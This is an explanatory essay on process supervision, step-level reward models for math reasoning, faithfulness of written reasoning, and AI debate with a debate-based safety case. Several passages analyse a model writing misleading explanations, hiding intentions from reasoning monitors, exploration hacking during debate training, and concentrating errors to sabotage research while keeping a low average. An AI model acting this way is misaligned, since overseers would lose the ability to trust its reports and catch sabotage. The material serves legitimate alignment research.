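In one version of process supervision, a model thinks, then writes down a proposed action, and a person judges how sensible it looks before anyone carries it out. The model's reward depends only on that judgement, regardless of the action's results. Researchers also call this *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, because training optimizes only the next step while the person judging it looks further ahead.

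Training on approval prevents one kind of failure. Suppose a model happens to gain access to extra computers and gets better results with them. Training on outcomes would reinforce whatever it did to gain access, while training on approval would do so only if the reviewer had looked at the plan and liked it.

The reviewer sees only the proposal, and the model may have spent hours on reasoning that nobody read. Training also rewards proposals for *looking* good, so a model may learn to write persuasive or even false supporting explanations when reviewers can't check them.

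A model could also acquire aims beyond the next step, such as a particular outcome for the whole project. A model with such aims will often propose steps that a careful reviewer likes, so step-by-step approval may strengthen the aims rather than remove them. The aims might do no harm until the model had a rare chance to act without review.

Approving each step also takes more work as projects become more complicated. Suppose a model that has spent months developing a drug proposes repeating one test at a lower temperature. A reviewer who hasn't followed the work can't tell whether the test is essential or pointless, and might have to redo much of the project to find out. Uesato and colleagues similarly observe that developers can reward a model for a chip layout that uses less power without knowing how to design chips, but judging each design decision takes an expert.

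Reviewers may also reject good steps they don't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake, but it turned out to be excellent. Requiring approval for every step would sometimes rule out the insights that make a more capable model useful.

### Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

Researchers can compare the two kinds of supervision on mathematics problems, because they can check both the steps and the final answers. Uesato and colleagues trained an AI model with 70 billion parameters on arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. In one method, the model wrote many solutions and learned from those with the right final answer, regardless of the steps. In another, it learned to imitate solutions that people had written out.

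The researchers also trained *reward models*, which score solutions to help choose the best of 96 attempts. They trained some only on whether each final answer was right, and others on solutions in which people had marked the first serious mistake. The table's last column covers only solutions with the right final answer.

| What the model learned from | How it chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Faulty steps behind right answers |
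|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two methods produced similar numbers of wrong answers but differed more in their reasoning. In one solution, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days. It correctly calculated that he uses six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and still reached the right answer, 12.

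The figures for reasoning are rough because each comes from 200 problems and the people marking the steps often disagreed. The 19.8 percent in the first row would be 7.9 percent if a mistake counted only when both markers saw it, and 31.7 percent if it counted when at least one did.

A reward model trained only on final answers gave scores that matched people's judgements of the steps 85 percent of the time, but matched whether the final answer was right only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that bad steps were easier for the model to recognise than wrong answers. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

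Scores can also show which answers to distrust. When the system in the last row of the table could decline the 30 percent of problems about which its reward model was least confident, its error rate on the problems it answered fell from 14.1 percent to 2.7 percent.

Later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used far more feedback on steps. They trained a reward model on about 800,000 marked steps from 75,000 solutions to harder problems. The model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is right. A solution with ten steps at 98 percent scores 0.82, but if one step drops to 30 percent, the score falls to 0.25.

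When this reward model chose among many attempts, the system solved 78.2 percent of 500 competition problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it got 72.9 percent right, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but step feedback also did better in a smaller experiment where both kinds of model were trained on the same solutions.

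Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers. Their results therefore show that feedback on steps helps a system find right answers, but they don't show how often the reasoning behind those answers was sound.

Neither experiment shows how well people can mark steps when they don't know the answer. Lightman's markers had the correct final answers, and Uesato's had complete model solutions. Someone who knows that the answer is 12 can look for the place where a solution that ends in 15 went wrong, but reviewers of the tram estimate have no correct answer or solution to compare it with.

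### Right answers from faulty steps

More recent studies have found faulty reasoning behind many right answers. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined a small model trained on final answers and sorted its faults into six kinds. One is declaring a rule true for every number after testing only a few cases. Another is the *miracle step*, in which the correct result appears after reasoning that doesn't lead to it.

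One explanation is that the model had memorized the answer. Mang and colleagues made it answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct one for 83 percent of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63 percent of those with other faults. If developers reward only the final answer, a model gets the same reward for recalling it as for working it out.

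Mang and colleagues then gave larger models 32 problems on which all of the small model's right answers had come from faulty reasoning. The reasoning was faulty in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Faulty reasoning is especially likely on these problems, so the rates on ordinary problems are probably lower, and newer models may do better.

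Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, tested 29 models on 200 new problems about inequalities. A simple problem of this type asks for the largest number $C$ such that

$$a+b \ge C\sqrt{ab}$$

for all positive $a$ and $b$. A model might try $a=b=1$, see that $C$ can't be more than 2, and answer 2. That is correct, but the model hasn't shown that the inequality holds for any other numbers.

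Five AI judges marked each solution, one checking the final answer and four checking for common faults in reasoning. When a solution had to satisfy all five, accuracy fell by as much as 65.5 percentage points. OpenAI's o1, one of the best models at the time, got only 8 percent of the problems fully right. Errors by the judges may explain some of the fall, since the one that checked for calculation errors agreed with people only 71 percent of the time.

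Flawed reasoning can be even more common in small models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analyses 10,734 written records of reasoning from three such models and classes the reasoning behind 50 to 69 percent of their right answers as flawed, depending on the model. These percentages depend on the study's passing score for reasoning, so they aren't directly comparable with Uesato's.

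Developers can reduce these faults by rewarding sound reasoning. When Mang and colleagues trained their small model with a marking scheme for each problem, miracle steps fell by 71 percent. The model was given 1,024 attempts at each problem from a 2024 competition, and the share it solved at least once with sound reasoning rose from 26.7 to 62.6 percent.

Many proofs have no final answer to compare with a key. For these, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained one AI model to find faults in proofs and used that model to train another to write them. The paper also added a check on whether the faults the first model reported were real. Confidence in the proofs then depends partly on how reliable the fault-finding model is.

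### When the answer is already known to be right

If a reliable answer key confirms that the answer is 12, reading the solution can't make anyone more certain of that. The steps can still matter for three reasons.

Sometimes people want the steps themselves. A pupil learning arithmetic needs a correct explanation as well as the right answer, and checking the answer doesn't show whether the explanation is correct.

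A model's steps also help predict whether its next answer will be right. Mang and colleagues describe faults such as reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes. The answer is right, but the same method turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. Suppose two models each get 90 of 100 problems right, but the first uses sound reasoning in 85 of them and the second in 45. The first should do much better on problems where shortcuts don't work.

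Finally, the answer key may be wrong. If a model's answer disagrees with the key and the reviewer finds no error in any step of the solution, the reviewer has good reason to recheck the key, as the errors in FrontierMath showed.

### Did the written reasoning produce the answer?

The main objection to relying on the steps is that a model's written reasoning may not be what led to its answer. Uesato and colleagues noted in 2022 that most of a model's reasoning may happen inside the network, where nobody reads it. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

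Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by cutting the reasoning short. They stopped a model after each word or part of a word and made it answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability it gives to its eventual answer after the first $k$ pieces, and $p_T$ is the probability after all $T$ of them, the importance of the reasoning is

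$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} D(p_k, p_T),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. A model that is already 95 percent sure of its answer before it starts writing, and is equally sure throughout, scores zero. Its reasoning may look careful, but the answer would have been the same without it.

They also tested whether the reasoning contained enough to support the answer. They deleted the answer from the reasoning and asked another AI model to work it out, once with the original question and once without. If the two attempts disagreed, the reasoning was probably too vague to determine the answer by itself.

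Yu and colleagues trained a small model on 40 kinds of task by rewarding right answers. Its accuracy improved, but its reasoning became less important to the answer on 19 of the tasks and less sufficient for reaching it on 17. Importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well on the tasks with low scores.

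The models had at most 7 billion parameters and could solve many of the tasks without reasoning, so these results are weak evidence of how often larger models write unfaithful reasoning on hard problems. Teaching the model with a few good worked solutions beforehand improved both measures, and so did rewarding them directly, without any loss of accuracy. The concern is not limited to small models, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

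If a reader wants the steps only to verify the result, and they form a complete and valid argument, it makes no difference whether the model used them to reach that result. For example, a reader can still check a proof that the model wrote after guessing the theorem, and the guess doesn't make the proof less valid.

Arguments about forecasts and policies are rarely complete in this way. Suppose there are ten good reasons for a new airport and ten against, and a model recommends building it and lists only the ten in favour. Every reason listed may pass a careful check. But the reader would also need to know why the model left out the ten against, and can't learn that from an unfaithful explanation.

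Readers also use written reasoning to find out whether a model is cheating or hiding something, which requires the reasoning to be faithful. Process supervision can make it less faithful, because rewarding steps that reviewers like and penalizing steps they don't can push a model to hide its intentions, just as training against its chain of thought can. Developers might reduce this conflict by rewarding only the explanation a model gives to users, but that would leave its private reasoning unsupervised.

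### How a debate finds a step that people can check

Complete arguments can be far too long to read. *Debate* is a proposed way to find the one step that matters. Two AI models argue about a claim, a person decides who won, and training rewards the winner. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explains how this is supposed to work for systems more capable than their judges.

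Suppose an AI model called Alice gives a total for 1,024 invoices, and the judge has time to read only one of them. Alice must divide the invoices in half and give a total for each half. The judge checks that the two totals add up to the original figure. Another model, Bob, picks the half whose total he disputes, and Alice divides that half in the same way. After ten divisions, one invoice is left, and the judge reads it.

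If Alice's original total was wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong at every stage, so Bob can follow the error down to an invoice that doesn't match. If her total was right and she gave the correct figure for each half, there is no such invoice. The judge only has to do ten additions and read one document to settle a claim about 1,024 invoices.

Results from complexity theory suggest that debate could let a judge decide questions whose full justification is too long for anyone to read. Suppose the judge works in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With two perfect debaters and a rule that lets them cross-examine each other, such a judge could correctly decide any question in a class called NEXP. The full justification for an answer to one of these questions can be exponentially long. For a question of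 100 symbols, it might take something like $2^{100}$ steps.

However, the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who always play as well as possible. Unlike the verifier in an interactive proof, the judge of a debate relies on Bob to find the error. If a single invoice is wrong and Bob picks the right half 99 percent of the time, he reaches it in about 90 percent of debates, so $f$ is about 10 percent. If he picks the right half 90 percent of the time, $f$ is about 65 percent. Bob may also have learned from the same data as Alice and so share her mistakes.

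In an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters may know that there is an error, but finding it would take more computing power than any realistic debater has. If Bob knew that Alice's total was wrong but had to guess which half of the invoices contained the error at each step, he would reach the faulty invoice about once in 1,000 debates.

Buhl and colleagues hope that a newer form of debate can avoid this problem. Alice breaks a claim into smaller claims, and Bob says how likely each one is instead of locating the mistake. The method requires *stability*, meaning that small changes in these probabilities don't change the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion needs 1,000 independent claims to be true. The conclusion is 90 percent likely if each claim is 99.99 percent likely, but only 37 percent likely if each is 99.9 percent likely. The method gives no answer for unstable questions like this one.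 That is safer than a wrong answer, but debate would be of little use if many important questions were unstable.

### Did training produce good debaters?

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute sketch one for an AI model that does research inside an AI company. The model works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, then sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre.

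The sketch makes four main claims: training has taught the model to debate well, a model that debates well rarely gives wrong answers, further training during use keeps the error rate low, and the model can't do serious harm with so few errors. It relies most directly on process evidence for the first claim.

Training should continue until neither debater could expect to do better by changing its strategy. Developers can see when the scores stop rising, but that may only mean that the debaters have stopped trying new strategies. In *exploration hacking*, a model avoids certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. If Bob never raises a particular kind of objection, nobody learns that it would have won, and Alice can keep making claims that it would have defeated.

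Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out and call it a major gap. One of their ideas is to keep Alice fixed while training Bob further. If Alice's score stays about the same, that is some evidence that Alice wasn't holding back. Another is to measure how much a trusted model improves when it chooses the best of many attempts, which indicates roughly how much improvement training should have produced.

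Trusting Lean's kernel also requires evidence of this kind, but the kernel is a small program that people can study line by line. Here the evidence must be about two AI models that may be more capable than anyone judging them.

Even with good debaters, the debate must be well designed. Since nobody can check the answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure in which judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. They want a proof that debate gives nearly the same results, and they assume that the imaginary procedure would mostly be right. One doubt is that a debater could use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, so that each part seems true on its own. Another is that some truths may be hard to defend step by step. For example, an experienced researcher can often sense that a project will fail without being able to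 prove it.

A low average error rate does not rule out harm. Suppose that 1 percent of a model's actions are wrong, that it takes 100 actions per session, and that sabotaging a paper takes ten wrong actions in one session. If errors were independent, sabotage would be possible in about one session in 13 million. But a model that concentrated its errors could make ten in every tenth session and still average 1 percent. The company would therefore need to limit the errors in each session as well as the average.

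*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes AI safety cases in general for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI safety cases often justify a finished system. The criticism applies less to the debate sketch, which specifies how developers should train the model and keep training it during use. But the sketch covers only one kind of harm in detail, research sabotage, and leaves others, such as the model escaping from the data centre, for separate arguments.

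Even with excellent debaters, the judge has to recognise which side is right. The judge's random mistakes should average out over many debates, but if the judge has a consistent bias, training will reward arguments that exploit it. Researchers can measure such biases by holding debates about mathematics problems with known answers, though judges may have different biases on questions that nobody can check.

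Experiments with weak judges provide some support for debate. According to Buhl and colleagues, studies from 2023 and 2024 with human and AI debaters found that debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked. Most of these studies used QuALITY, a collection of questions about long passages, and let only the debaters read the passages. They gave debaters little opportunity to break claims into smaller ones. The benefit had not carried over to experiments where the information gap was smaller or absent. A judge can settle a dispute about a passage by asking to see the relevant sentence, but may have no similar way to settle a dispute when the debaters are simply better at physics.
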